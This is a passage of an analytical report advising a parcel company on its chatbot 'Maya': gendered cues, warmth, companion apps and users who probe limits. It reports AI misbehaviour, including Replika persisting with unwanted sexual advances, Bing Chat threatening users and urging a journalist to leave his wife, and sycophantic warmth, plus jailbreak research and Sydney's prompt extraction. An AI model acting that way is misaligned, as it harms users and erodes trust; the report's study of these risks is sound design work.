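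- Reina and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a male, female or neutral voice made no significant difference to people's attitudes towards the small robot Nao. That may be because Nao looks too unlike a person for anyone to expect a particular gender.

None of these experiments tested whether a neutral voice is harder to understand, which would matter to customers who are elderly, hard of hearing or standing in a noisy street. National Geographic reports that reactions to a gendered voice seem to depend on factors such as age, the listener's gender and how the listener understands the assistant's task. An average across all customers could therefore hide a group that struggles with a particular voice.

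In Reina and colleagues' experiment, non-binary participants rated all three kinds of face lower than men and women did, including the neutral ones. The researchers recommend offering varied and customisable faces instead of looking for a single neutral one. That could suit the parcel company's customers, but it would also let those who want to flirt choose a young woman's face. Because users would be choosing their own version, any comparison between versions would have the same problem as the chat logs.

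A male persona is another option. Students in Silvervarg and colleagues' study abused the male agent least, but participants in Bazazi and colleagues' game distrusted AI labelled male. Reina and colleagues cite a shop experiment in which people penalised male robots more severely than female ones for errors, especially when the robots looked human. With a male persona, an assistant that often gives wrong dates might get fewer sexual advances but harsher complaints. A male name also doesn't protect against insults. At the car dealership, 38% of users abused the version of "Gerd Müller" that blamed them.

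*State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* raises a more basic objection, asking whether developers should drop female personas to avoid abuse or whether users' attitudes should change instead. A parcel company has little power over its customers' attitudes, but it can decide how its assistant answers those customers.

### What voice assistants offer by default

The best-known criticism of female assistants is a 2019 report from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Its title, *I'd blush if I could*, was Siri's reply to a sexist insult. According to Scroll.in, UNESCO found that most voice assistants had female voices and replies that were "obliging and eager to please", and argued that this reinforced the idea of women as subservient. Its recommendations included no longer making assistants female by default, according to an article circulated by The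 Hustle. UNESCO was mainly concerned with stereotypes, so its report isn't evidence that changing the default would reduce harassment.

At the time, Siri, Alexa and Microsoft's now-discontinued Cortana had female names and personalities as well as female voices, according to Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project. Changing only the voice of such an assistant leaves much of its gender in place.

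Voice assistants now offer more choice of voice, but their default voices seem to have changed less. UTS wrote in January 2026 that assistants "almost always default to female". techUK describes the same tendency but notes that Siri's UK English setting is an exception. Users of Alexa, Siri and other assistants can switch voices, but the University of Waterloo reports that the most popular assistants haven't incorporated the gender-neutral voices that developers have created. As a result, there is little evidence from everyday use on whether neutral voices reduce harassment or annoy customers.

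### Deciding on Maya's cues

The evidence differs a good deal from one cue to another, partly because researchers often change several together.

| Cue | Best evidence on how people behave | What nobody has established |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A female label led people to exploit an AI more in a game | Whether a name alone changes insults or advances |
| Face or body | Female agents received more abuse than male or androgynous ones | Whether a small photograph has the same effect as a full character |
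| Voice | The Alexa chatbot with a female persona received gender-based abuse, with no male version for comparison | Whether changing only the voice reduces it |
| Apparent race | Robots that looked Black or Asian received more dehumanising comments | Whether the same happens in conversations with a chatbot |

For the parcel company, the photograph is the easiest cue to give up. It suggests a gender, age, race and degree of attractiveness, and it doesn't help customers find their parcels. A picture of a van would avoid these suggestions. The case for dropping the name is less clear. "Delivery assistant" is safer than "Maya", but there is little evidence that a name alone causes harm, and a company with good reasons for keeping one could test it without the photograph. If the company adds a phone line, it should try several voices and measure how well customers understand each one, as well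 as how often they abuse it.

A single measure would miss some of the ways the choice can fail. If customers still call the assistant "she" after the company removes the photograph, another cue, perhaps the wording, still suggests a woman. If sexual advances fall but insults rise by the same amount, the total amount of abuse hasn't changed. If both fall but more customers abandon the conversation, the plainer assistant may be putting off people who would have behaved well.

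Most of this research predates language models that can hold a fluent conversation. The chatbots in the 2008 and 2012 studies often gave odd or irrelevant replies, which may have encouraged people to play with them. A current model can follow a flirtatious remark and answer in character, which could make a female persona either more tempting or more awkward to harass. Newer evidence is scarce even on related questions. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that addressed chatbots and violence against women and girls, a subject that includes chatbots harassing users. Half of them concerned one companion app, Replika, and nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier.

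Gender is also harder to control in fluent models because what they write can make them seem male or female. If offering emotional support makes ChatGPT seem female, an assistant with no name, face or voice could start to seem female once its developer makes it more sympathetic. The parcel company therefore has to consider how warm Maya should be when it chooses her gender.

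## Choosing how warm and personal the assistant is

An assistant with no name or face can still be friendly, so the company has to decide separately how warm Maya's tone should be, whether she claims feelings of her own, and whether she refers to a shared history with the customer. She already tells him she hopes he is having a good week. The company could also have her say that she feels awful about the delay, or that she remembers his last two late parcels.

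Friendliness, claims of having feelings, and memory of past conversations might each draw flirtation or sexual requests. People sometimes mistake friendliness for interest, even in shop staff who are paid to be friendly. An assistant that claims feelings may seem able to return a customer's affection, and one that remembers him may seem to have a relationship with him. But warmth might also calm customers who would otherwise be rude. The largest recent experiment on warmth measured how much people used an assistant but didn't measure how well they treated it.

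### A warm persona on a general assistant

*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Agnes AI, a Singapore-based assistant that chats, answers questions and makes images, videos, slides and reports. In December 2025, the platform randomly assigned 9,586 newly registered users to one of two personas for 18 days. The personas had the same language model and features, and differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

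One was a relational persona, designed to be warm, empathetic and engaging. Its instructions were to sound like a trusted confidant, acknowledge the user's feelings before answering, say "we", and ask how the user felt about the conversation. The non-relational persona gave the answer first, used few words and didn't mirror emotions.

| Outcome over the 18 days | Change with the relational persona |
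|---|---|
| Chat rounds (a user's message and the replies to it) | +24.2% |
| Total time in conversation | +10.6% |
| Files created | +12.3% |
| Later sessions opened with a task | +12.2% |
| Later sessions opened for social purposes | +49.4% |
| Later sessions opened to find something out | No significant change |

The experiment didn't measure abuse or sexual content as outcomes, so it can't show whether warmth increases either. The social category includes some romantic requests, such as asking the assistant to play the user's girlfriend. But it also includes small talk, thanks, relationship advice and "Merry Christmas!", and the researchers don't say how much of it was romantic.

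The 49.4% increase is in the number of later social sessions, not the number of people who had them. The share of users with at least one such session rose by only 1.2 percentage points. Judging from the reported change in odds, that was a rise from about 6% to about 7%. Roughly a fifth more people had a later social session, and those who did had about a quarter more of them.

Both this figure and the increase in chat rounds are less certain than they look. Li and colleagues used Poisson regression, which exaggerates certainty when a few people account for much of the activity. That was the case on Agnes, where users averaged 10.8 chat rounds with a standard deviation of 41. In a simpler analysis, the increase was 2.3 rounds per user, with an uncertainty range of about 0.7 to 4.0. The relational persona probably made people talk more, but the increase could be from 7% to just over 40%.

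Some of the extra rounds may have little to do with a bond between the user and the assistant, since users will send more messages just to answer an assistant that keeps asking how they feel. The two sets of instructions differed in tone, vocabulary, sentence length and handling of upset users, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. It also provides little evidence about the effect of an assistant claiming to have feelings, since the relational instructions focused on the user's emotions and didn't tell the model to claim any of its own.

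The results for first sessions are more useful to the parcel company. Users wrote their opening message before seeing a reply, so the persona couldn't have influenced it. About a third opened socially. The relational persona increased chat rounds by 16% among those users and among users who opened with a question. Among users who opened with a task, the increase was only 0.7%, which was not significant. Nearly all of the parcel company's customers arrive with a task, so a warmer Maya may not make their conversations much longer. This is only a rough guide, because making a video is more enjoyable than chasing a parcel.

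### How longer conversations raise the count

If a warm persona does make people talk more, boundary testing can increase without anyone behaving worse. The Agnes data show by how much. Users averaged 10.771 chat rounds, 50.8% of them had the relational persona, and the simpler analysis put the difference between the groups at 2.326 rounds. If *n* is the average for the non-relational group:

0.508 × (*n* + 2.326) + 0.492 × *n* = 10.771

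This gives about 9.6 rounds per user for the non-relational persona and 11.9 for the relational one. The table assumes that 1% of messages are boundary testing, since the researchers didn't measure the rate, and treats each round as one message.

| Per 100 users | Non-relational | Relational, same behaviour per message | Relational, extra messages all harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 959 | 1,192 | 1,192 |
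| Boundary-testing messages | 9.6 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| Rate per message | 1% | 1% | 0.8% |

In the middle column, users send 24% more boundary-testing messages, although any given message is no more likely to test a boundary. A company that compared only totals would wrongly conclude that warmth makes people ruder. In the last column, the rate per message falls by a fifth, although users send as many insults and advances as before.

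If staff review every abusive message, they will have 24% more to read in the middle case, whatever the reason. But the higher total doesn't show that the persona changed how people behave.

A warm persona can also raise the overall rate of boundary testing by increasing the share of social conversations, even if people behave the same within each kind of conversation. Suppose boundary testing makes up 0.5% of messages in task conversations and 3% in social ones. If social conversations supply 20% of all messages, the overall rate is 1%. If warmth raises their share to 25%, the overall rate rises to about 1.1%.

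Researchers can account for this by comparing users who arrived for the same reason. On Agnes, they could group users by their opening message. Maya greets customers before they type anything, so her manner may already affect their first message. The parcel company would do better to group customers by something it knew before the chat, such as whether the parcel was late.

### Companion apps sell what a parcel company would call an advance

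Companion apps offer characters that act as friends or partners, combining warmth, claimed feelings and shared history. It is hard to tell from these apps whether those traits attract sexual talk, because such talk is often invited or sold there, as with the role-play on Character.AI described earlier. It becomes boundary testing only if a user tries to push the character past the app's limits or carries on after it has declined.

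*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps in November 2025. One researcher followed a script through each app, from signing up to cancelling a subscription, and others annotated design features. Of their 575 annotations, 171 concerned humanlike design. The most common humanlike feature was implying that a character had emotions, desires or other inner states, followed by suggesting that it could do things in the physical world, such as going out for coffee. Characters often professed a connection with the user very soon after meeting. Linky, Paradot and Replika also assigned levels to the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels unlocked features such as greater "intimacy".

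| App | Annotations of humanlike design | Annotations of objectification and erotica |
|---|---|---|
| Paradot | 58 | 4 |
| Replika | 51 | 0 |
| Nomi | 25 | 2 |
| HiWaifu | 19 | 2 |
| Linky | 18 | 24 |

The two columns show that apps with more humanlike features don't consistently have more erotic ones. Linky has the fewest humanlike features and three-quarters of the erotic ones, while Replika has many humanlike features and no erotic ones. The developer's decision to offer sexual content seems to matter more than how human the characters appear.

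The study compared only five apps. It counted features noticed during short tests, and didn't measure how often users encounter them or what users do. On Linky, the researchers registered as a man looking for female characters, though erotic content had started to appear before they stated a preference. Still, anyone who cites companion apps as evidence that humanlike chatbots attract sexual behaviour has to show that the apps didn't prompt it.

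### When the chatbot makes the advances

Some companion chatbots have made unwanted sexual advances to users. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied reviews of Replika posted on the Google Play Store between 2017 and 2023. A language model searched 35,105 negative reviews and picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the chatbot. The researchers read these and rejected 240, which left 800.

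In 177 of the 800 reviews, users said the chatbot persisted after they had objected. In another 85, users described safety features that didn't work. Reviewers had told the chatbot to stop, voted down its messages, or set the relationship to "friend" or "brother", and it still made advances. In 106 reviews, users said the chatbot had sent or requested unwanted photographs. In 93, users described what looked like a sales technique, in which the chatbot began a romantic or sexual exchange and the app then prompted them to subscribe to continue it.

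The timing also suggests that the design contributed to the complaints. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies, including erotic ones. Complaints fell sharply after the developers restricted sexual features in response to action by Italy's data protection authority. Other things changed over the same period, including press coverage, which may have prompted more people to complain.

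The 800 reviews are 2.3% of the negative ones, but they don't measure how often Replika harassed people. Most users never write a review, and those who do may leave out what they said first. In the companion-app conversations in *Illusions of Intimacy*, users were usually the first to send harmful content. Both findings could be true, since people rarely complain about an exchange they started and enjoyed.

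If a chatbot makes sexual advances, any count of its users' behaviour becomes unreliable. When a user plays along, his reply contains sexual language, so a classifier may record it as a sexual advance by the user. If he swears at the chatbot and tells it to leave him alone, the classifier may record verbal abuse. Even a polite refusal may contain enough sexual words for a word list to flag it. All three users would count as boundary testers, even though the chatbot made the advance.

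Adjusting for conversation length doesn't solve this, because the chatbot's advances change what people say as well as how much. Researchers have to record who first made the conversation sexual and count separately what users did before that point. They also need to know what the app was selling at the time. An app that turns warm characters into sexual ones when users subscribe would show a strong link between warmth and sexual talk, but the link would come from the business model.

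Earlier users can influence the chatbot too. Namvarpour and colleagues report that by August 2021 Replika ran on a model that its developers had adjusted using user feedback. If enough people rewarded flirtation, the model could have learned to flirt with newcomers who had shown no interest. Cleverbot has a similar problem because it repeats what earlier users typed. Even a newcomer's first conversation may therefore not show how people treat a chatbot that hasn't provoked them.

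The parcel company could make a milder version of the same mistake. If it tells Maya to be engaging, Maya might answer a compliment with "You're making me blush", and a customer who then flirts is partly responding to that reply.

### Claimed feelings and a shared history

A conversation can become intimate in small steps, each of which seems harmless. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to this. One model played a user who gradually became more attached to the assistant, often romantically, over as many as 12 exchanges. The simulated user might thank the assistant warmly at first, later say that he felt a real connection, and end by treating their relationship as one of the most important in his life.

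The simulated users escalated by crediting the assistant with a mind, expressing attachment to it, and depending on it, both separately and together. In comparison conversations, the same characters didn't escalate. Two models, one of which had also played the user, scored each reply from 0 (maintained a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraged the user). When the users escalated in all three ways at once, six of the eight assistants encouraged them significantly more than in the comparison conversations.

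This suggests how warmth could lead to advances. If a customer tells Maya that she's the only one who listens to him, and she replies that she enjoys their talks too, his next message may well be more personal. However, the experiment measured the behaviour of models, not real users, and the simulated users were told to continue even if the assistant resisted. The scoring is also shaky because the two judging models reached opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons, although they agreed on how the eight assistants ranked.

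Singh and colleagues found larger differences between models from different companies than between models from the same company. A business's choice of supplier may therefore affect how its assistant handles a lonely or flirtatious customer, even if the business's instructions stay the same. The tests used models available in April 2026, so the parcel company would need to repeat them on the model it plans to use.

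The evidence on shared history is weaker. On Agnes, the relational persona increased the number of sessions by 3.4% in the first six days, 25.4% in the next six and 30.4% in the last six. This pattern is consistent with users gradually forming a relationship with the assistant, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of remembering because every user had one continuous conversation, whichever persona they were assigned. The estimates for the later periods are also imprecise.

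Memory can also prevent unwanted intimacy. One reviewer complained that Replika talked dirty on the second day, after the reviewer had mentioned having a boyfriend and wanting only friendship. A chatbot that remembered this might have behaved better. The parcel company can separate the two uses of memory, so that Maya could remember that a customer prefers deliveries after six without saying that she has been thinking about him.

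Changing a warm persona may upset customers who have become attached to it. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed the companion's personality. Customers are unlikely to react this way to changes in a parcel assistant. But for an assistant that people use every day, starting plain and adding warmth later is probably safer than starting warm and having to remove it.

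Users won't reliably complain when an assistant becomes too personal. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily objected to sexualised role-play by the chatbot, but they often missed flattery or accepted it as normal for a chatbot. Customers would probably complain if Maya propositioned them, but they might not if she flattered them, even if the flattery encouraged some of them to flirt.

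### What model developers' rules say

The parcel company will probably build Maya on another company's model, which comes with that company's rules. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. An earlier version's default style was "warm, empathetic, and helpful", according to OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*.

The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec removed most of the detailed guidance on style. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the rules now follow five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to people's circumstances, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work they can rely on.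 An assistant could meet that standard by politely giving the right delivery date, without sounding affectionate.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI removed "kindness" and played down "love humanity" as if they were matters of style. He considers the new version otherwise similar to the old one and notes that its absolute prohibitions haven't changed.

OpenAI now sets fewer defaults, so a company's own instructions matter more. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on what users prefer, and that a new section covers how models should use memories and past conversations. A customer who flirts with Maya is, in a way, expressing a preference about style. Professional norms discourage flirting back, and a model might not always balance the two as the company would like. Newsroom America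 reports that developers can direct their own applications within the boundaries OpenAI sets, so the company can tell the model not to flirt.

The rules on honesty affect whether the assistant should claim to have feelings. Newsroom America describes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. "I feel awful about your parcel" is hard to reconcile with that, because nobody at the company knows whether the model feels anything. "I'm sorry your parcel is late" is an ordinary courtesy, and few customers would take it as a claim that Maya has feelings.

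Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and reserves firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. A model with a strong character may bring some of it to a persona meant to be plain, so the company should check how Maya sounds on each model it considers.

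Models may not fully follow their developers' published rules. KIberblick quotes OpenAI as saying that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A parcel assistant has no reason to take part in sexual role-play, even if the underlying model would allow it. The parcel company should therefore check its chosen supplier's current rules on sexual content, write stricter ones for Maya if necessary, and test whether the assistant follows them.

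### Warm, neutral or dependent on the task

The best argument for warmth is that it can make an assistant more useful to people who want to explore something. On Agnes, users who opened with a question created 18.7% more files in their first session when the assistant had the relational persona. Li and colleagues caution that more files don't prove that users achieved what they wanted. But a tutoring service or a writing assistant might reasonably accept some extra boundary testing if people stay longer and do more.

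Making a chatbot warmer may also make it less accurate. Shi and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them less reliable and more likely to agree with users, especially users who seemed vulnerable. Agnes's developers used instructions instead of training, and instructions may not have the same effect. If they did, a warmer Maya would give wrong delivery dates more often, and errors are the best-established reason people get frustrated with chatbots and abuse them.

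If an assistant has a narrow job, the company loses little by giving it a neutral persona, which is the main reason to choose one. Users who came to Agnes with a task had no significant benefit from warmth in their first session. A neutral persona also keeps conversations short, which leaves less opportunity for boundary testing, and gives customers less to interpret as personal interest. But these experiments don't show that it lowers the rate of insults or advances per message. A neutral assistant needn't be cold, since the company can keep "please" and "sorry" while dropping the questions about the customer's week.

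Li and colleagues suggest matching the persona to what each user wants. Software could do this by judging the opening message and giving the warmer persona to people who seem sociable, but that could make boundary testing worse. The researchers' scheme counts a request to play someone's girlfriend as social, so a system built on it would give the warmer persona to the customers most likely to make advances. It would also misjudge some users, since the automatic labels disagreed with human judgement in 16% of the first sessions the researchers checked.

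The parcel company would be safer varying the persona by task. Maya could use a plain, polite tone for tracking and briefly acknowledge the inconvenience once when a parcel is late. Repeated sympathy is riskier. The relational persona on Agnes was instructed to apologise and validate an upset user's feelings, but at the car dealership described earlier, the chatbot that kept apologising received more abuse than the one that just asked for another date. The company has little reason to have Maya claim feelings or talk about her relationship with a customer in any of these tasks.

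The company can check whether Maya is still too personal by looking in the transcripts at what she said just before each flirtatious or sexual message. If many of these messages follow a compliment, a personal question or a claim to feel something, the company should remove those lines and see whether the rate falls. If most are customers' first messages, the cause is more likely to be Maya's name, her photograph or the customers themselves, and changing her tone is unlikely to help much.

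## Planning for users who probe the assistant's limits

Some of the parcel company's customers will test Maya's limits without insulting her or flirting with her. They will press her for a refund she isn't allowed to give, try to make her criticise the company, or question her until she contradicts herself. People do this for different reasons, so a measure that deters some of them may have no effect on others, or may even encourage them.

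### Why people probe

Customers may test the assistant to find out how much it can do before they trust it with a problem, or because they suspect that a person is typing the replies. They may also be bored, or want something funny to show their friends. A few will want to do harm, for instance by cheating the company out of money.

The best evidence on these motives comes from *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, for which Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in the two months after ChatGPT's release. Most of the participants did it in their own time and for its own sake. One described wondering whether a model would do something, then losing an hour or two to trial and error. Another asked, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Part of the fun was surprise, even when an attempt failed. One man asked for a fight between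 two fictional characters, got a scene in which they hugged and discussed their feelings, and liked it better than what he had asked for.

Many interviewees also mentioned getting credit from other people. One had written a post about ChatGPT that about 100,000 people saw, and another hoped somebody would hire him to do this work. Publicity can draw in others too. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of people who research such attacks, reports that they often took up the subject because they had seen users share conversations in which those users got round a model's safeguards.

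Another motive was to warn people. Many interviewees worried about what might happen if nobody tested these systems in public. A customer who makes Maya misbehave and posts the result may think he is helping the company.

The interviews are a poor guide to malice because Inie and colleagues recruited people who published their attacks openly, and those people said they meant no harm. The interviewees were also enthusiasts, mostly men, and many worked in computing, so the study can't show how common each motive is among ordinary customers. It also didn't cover people who want to know whether they are talking to a machine. The evidence for that motive comes from Jabberwacky's users, who kept trying to work out which side of the conversation was human.

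The most common metaphor in Inie and colleagues' interviews was a fortress with walls to get around, followed by an object to push about. A few interviewees spoke of the model as a captive or servant, but most of the metaphors did not involve a person. This supports the suspicion that people can look for loopholes without imagining a mind behind the rules. If so, replacing Maya with the text box would do little to discourage them, because both have the same rules. Maya probably matters more to people who wonder whether she is real, or who think it would be funny to make a cheerful young woman say something dreadful. This is a guess, because the interviewees were mostly attacking general-purpose models rather than a company's named character.

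### Tay, Lee Luda and Sydney

People who think humanlike personas invite probing often cite three chatbots that went wrong in public.

In 2016, users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which had the persona of a teenage girl, to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft took Tay offline, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. Tay's successor, Zo, avoided politics and religion.

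In December 2020, the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger. About 750,000 people used it within weeks. Some swapped advice online on how to draw it into sexual conversations, and others got it to make hateful remarks about minorities. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot in January 2021. The company also faced a privacy scandal because it had trained the chatbot on people's private messages. In 2022, Scatter Lab relaunched it with a new language model and stronger protection against abuse.

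Soon after Bing Chat launched in February 2023, users extracted its hidden instructions and its code name, "Sydney", which Microsoft never meant to make public. They began asking the chatbot about its rules and feelings. In long conversations it threatened some users, and it told a New York Times journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges, later relaxed the limit, and let users choose between three tones.

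All three had a strong character, but they also had weak safeguards, and they were new and heavily publicised, which attracted people who wanted to see what would happen. Nobody released a plain version of any of them at the same time for comparison. The developers' repairs don't isolate the effect of persona either, because they changed the safeguards, the model or the length of conversations and left much of the character in place.

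Two comparisons suggest that circumstances mattered a good deal. In its apology for Tay, Microsoft pointed out that some 40 million people were using XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot with a similar persona, without a comparable disaster. But China's internet is heavily censored, so XiaoIce's users may have had less freedom to test its limits. ChatGPT had no face or life story, yet Inie and colleagues describe many screenshots from people who got round its restrictions as soon as it came out. A plain persona evidently doesn't protect a widely discussed product.

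### Do people exploit machines more than people?

Experiments can remove the publicity. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had Americans play games for small sums of money with either an anonymous person or an AI. In the Trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for himself with nothing for his partner. Each point was worth two cents, so betraying a trusting partner earned him an extra 60 cents.

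The researchers programmed the AI to cooperate as often as people had. Participants said they expected it to be about as cooperative as a person, but they still treated it worse than they treated people.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Reciprocity, final move | 43% | 22% |
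| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% (not significant) |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, both players choose at the same time, and each does better by betraying a cooperative partner. In Reciprocity, the partner has already taken a risk purely out of kindness. People who exploited an AI partner in that game felt much less guilty than people who exploited a human one.

The Stag Hunt is the most useful of these games for thinking about probing. Betraying a cooperative partner in this game leaves that partner with nothing and halves the betrayer's own winnings. People treated the AI hardly any worse than a human partner here, so they seem to have exploited it in the other games for their own gain rather than to beat a machine.

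In a repeat of the Trust game, participants still exploited the AI when they were told that its winnings went to an institution. This matters to the parcel company because its customers know that any money Maya gives away belongs to a business.

The effect varies by country. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the Trust game, 66% of second players cooperated with a person and 56% with the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. There may still be a small gap in Japan, but in this game it was significantly smaller than the American one. Japanese participants who exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans. A company that operates in several countries shouldn't assume that customers everywhere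 will treat Maya the same way.

### Whether humanlike cues make people more honest

None of those games gave the AI a name, a face or a manner, so they can't show what effect Maya's cues would have. Research on dishonest customers is more relevant. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found across four studies that people were more inclined to cheat an AI or a robot than a person, because they expected to feel less guilty about it. Giving the machine humanlike features reduced the cheating.

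Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, asked 303 people to imagine discovering that a shop had charged them $1.69 for an item priced at $16.90. On a seven-point scale, their intention to report the mistake averaged 5.60 if a human cashier had served them, 5.03 if an AI had, and 4.48 if they had used a self-checkout machine. The researchers attributed the difference between the last two figures to the AI being more humanlike, but an AI checkout also differs from a self-checkout in other ways, such as who scans the shopping. In a further study of 147 people, those who thought of AI as more humanlike were more inclined to own up. However, their view of AI accounted for less than 5% of the variation in that inclination, and the researchers only measured people's existing views.

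Newer experiments cast doubt on the role of guilt. Espartel, Rohden and Araújo (2026), in *No one is watching*, had 128 people imagine that a system error had given them an extra £200 off a computer. They were more inclined to keep the money when an AI had served them than when an employee called Alex had (5.41 against 4.74 out of 7), and feeling less judged was the explanation that best fitted their answers. In a later experiment, some participants first wrote about a time when they had worried about someone's opinion of them. This didn't make people who dealt with the AI feel judged, which suggests that they didn't believe the AI could think badly of them.

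If anticipated guilt keeps people honest, cues that suggest Maya has feelings might help. But if people are honest because they fear judgement, giving her a name and a smile may achieve little, because customers will still know that she can't disapprove of them. Espartel and colleagues didn't vary the AI's humanlike cues, so we can't tell from their work whether such cues would help.

These results are a reason to hesitate before choosing a plain text box for everything. A plain assistant may be safer with angry customers, but users may be slightly more tempted to cheat it. However, most of this evidence is what people said they would do in an imagined shop. Humanlike cues can also backfire in games, as the experiment with gender-labelled AI showed.

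### How far cheating resembles probing

The resemblance is closest when a customer wants something. A man who falsely tells Maya that his parcel never came acts much like the second player in the Trust game. He is taking advantage of something built to be cooperative, and he probably feels less guilty than he would lying to a member of staff.

Somebody who spends an evening trying to make Maya swear gives up his own time and gains no money, unlike a player who exploits the AI in the games. The games also gave players a button for betrayal, so they didn't have to think of it or work out how to do it, whereas people like those Inie and colleagues interviewed get most of their pleasure from finding the weak spot. People in the Stag Hunt didn't go out of their way to harm the AI at their own expense, so the exploitation results give little reason to expect more of this playful probing.

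### Attempts and successes

A persona could change how many people probe, how often they succeed, or both. The number of successes in a month is:

successes = customers who probe × attempts per customer × success rate per attempt

The table uses invented figures for 100,000 customers, with three attempts by each person who probes.

| | Text box | Maya, if she attracts more probing but resists it better | Maya, if she attracts no more probing but gives way more easily |
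|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who probe | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts | 3,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Success rate | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Successes | 60 | 60 | 120 |

If a company counted only successes, it would see no difference between the first two columns, even though Maya had doubled the number of people trying. If it counted only attempts, it would miss the problem in the last column.

Some people persist, so even a low success rate per attempt can leave them with a substantial chance of succeeding. If each attempt has a 2% chance and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Most of the non-professional interviewees estimated that they spend between 15 minutes and an afternoon on a single attack.

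Research on language models' personas concerns how often attacks succeed. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open-weight models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the models' internal activity as they answered questions. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the model's default, a helpful assistant. Consultants and reviewers were close to this default, while ghosts and bards were far from it. When the researchers altered the internal activity to push a model away from the default, it became more likely to take on other identities. A model's distance from the default also affected the success rate of attacks that rely on changing its persona. Keeping the activity within its normal range reduced harmful replies without making the models less capable.

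Emotional disclosures and questions about the models' own nature also moved them away from the default during conversations, while practical tasks kept them close to it. Bing Chat's behaviour in long conversations about itself looks similar, though it ran on a different model. A customer who keeps asking Maya what it is like to be her may therefore make her less restrained without intending to.

This gives the company only a modest reason to keep Maya's character close to that of an ordinary helpful assistant, because Lu and colleagues changed the models' internal activity rather than writing "You are Maya" in a set of instructions, and they used models from 2024 and 2025.

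If the company shows Maya's photograph to customers but doesn't give it to the model, the photograph can change only who attempts an attack and what they try. It can't directly affect how the model responds. Her tone and any feelings she claims are in the model's instructions, so they could affect both what users attempt and whether they succeed.

Lu and colleagues didn't count how many users try to break a persona, and the exploitation experiments counted choices in games and shops. It is therefore still unknown whether Maya would attract more probing than the text box. To find out, the company would have to assign customers to the two versions at random and count the people who probe, whether or not they succeed.

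### Planning for each motive

Some probing stops when the customer gets an answer. Maya should give customers who test what she can do a short, accurate list of her tasks. If a customer asks whether she is a person, she should say that she is software, in the same words every time. Chaves and Gerosa group users' tests with harassment under "damage control", but a customer who asks whether Maya is a person has done nothing wrong, and a coy reply gives him a reason to keep probing.

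People who probe for fun or for an audience are harder to satisfy. The company can at least avoid challenging them, for example by boasting that Maya never loses her temper or giving her a secret past to uncover. It should also be wary of witty refusals, since an unexpected reply can be as rewarding as a successful attack, while a brief, predictable refusal gives people less to post.

The company shouldn't rely on persona at all to guard against people who want money. The refund system should check each claim against the delivery records itself, so that persuading Maya doesn't release any money. The company could also tell customers that it audits claims. Espartel and colleagues found some support for this, as feeling less judged by an AI mattered most to people who cared less about being moral and thought nobody would find out. The support is weak, because a simpler test of whether auditing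 narrowed the gap between human and AI service showed no effect.

Some successful probes also do more harm than others. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed saw little harm in a rude reply that only the prober reads, and much more in an attack that reaches other people. A rude poem about late deliveries would embarrass the parcel company, but revealing another customer's address could endanger someone. The company should give Maya access only to the records of the customer she is talking to, whatever her persona.

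The plan can fail by being too strict. If customers who ask one harmless question about Maya's nature get a warning and then leave, the company is treating curiosity as an attack. The company can also misread a sudden rise in probing. Many of the jailbreaks in Zeng and colleagues' logs were copies, so the company should count distinct messages as well as the total. If hundreds of people send nearly the same words within a few days, somebody has probably posted a method online, and changing Maya's name or tone won't fix the weakness it exploits.

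## Deciding how the assistant answers insults and sexual advances

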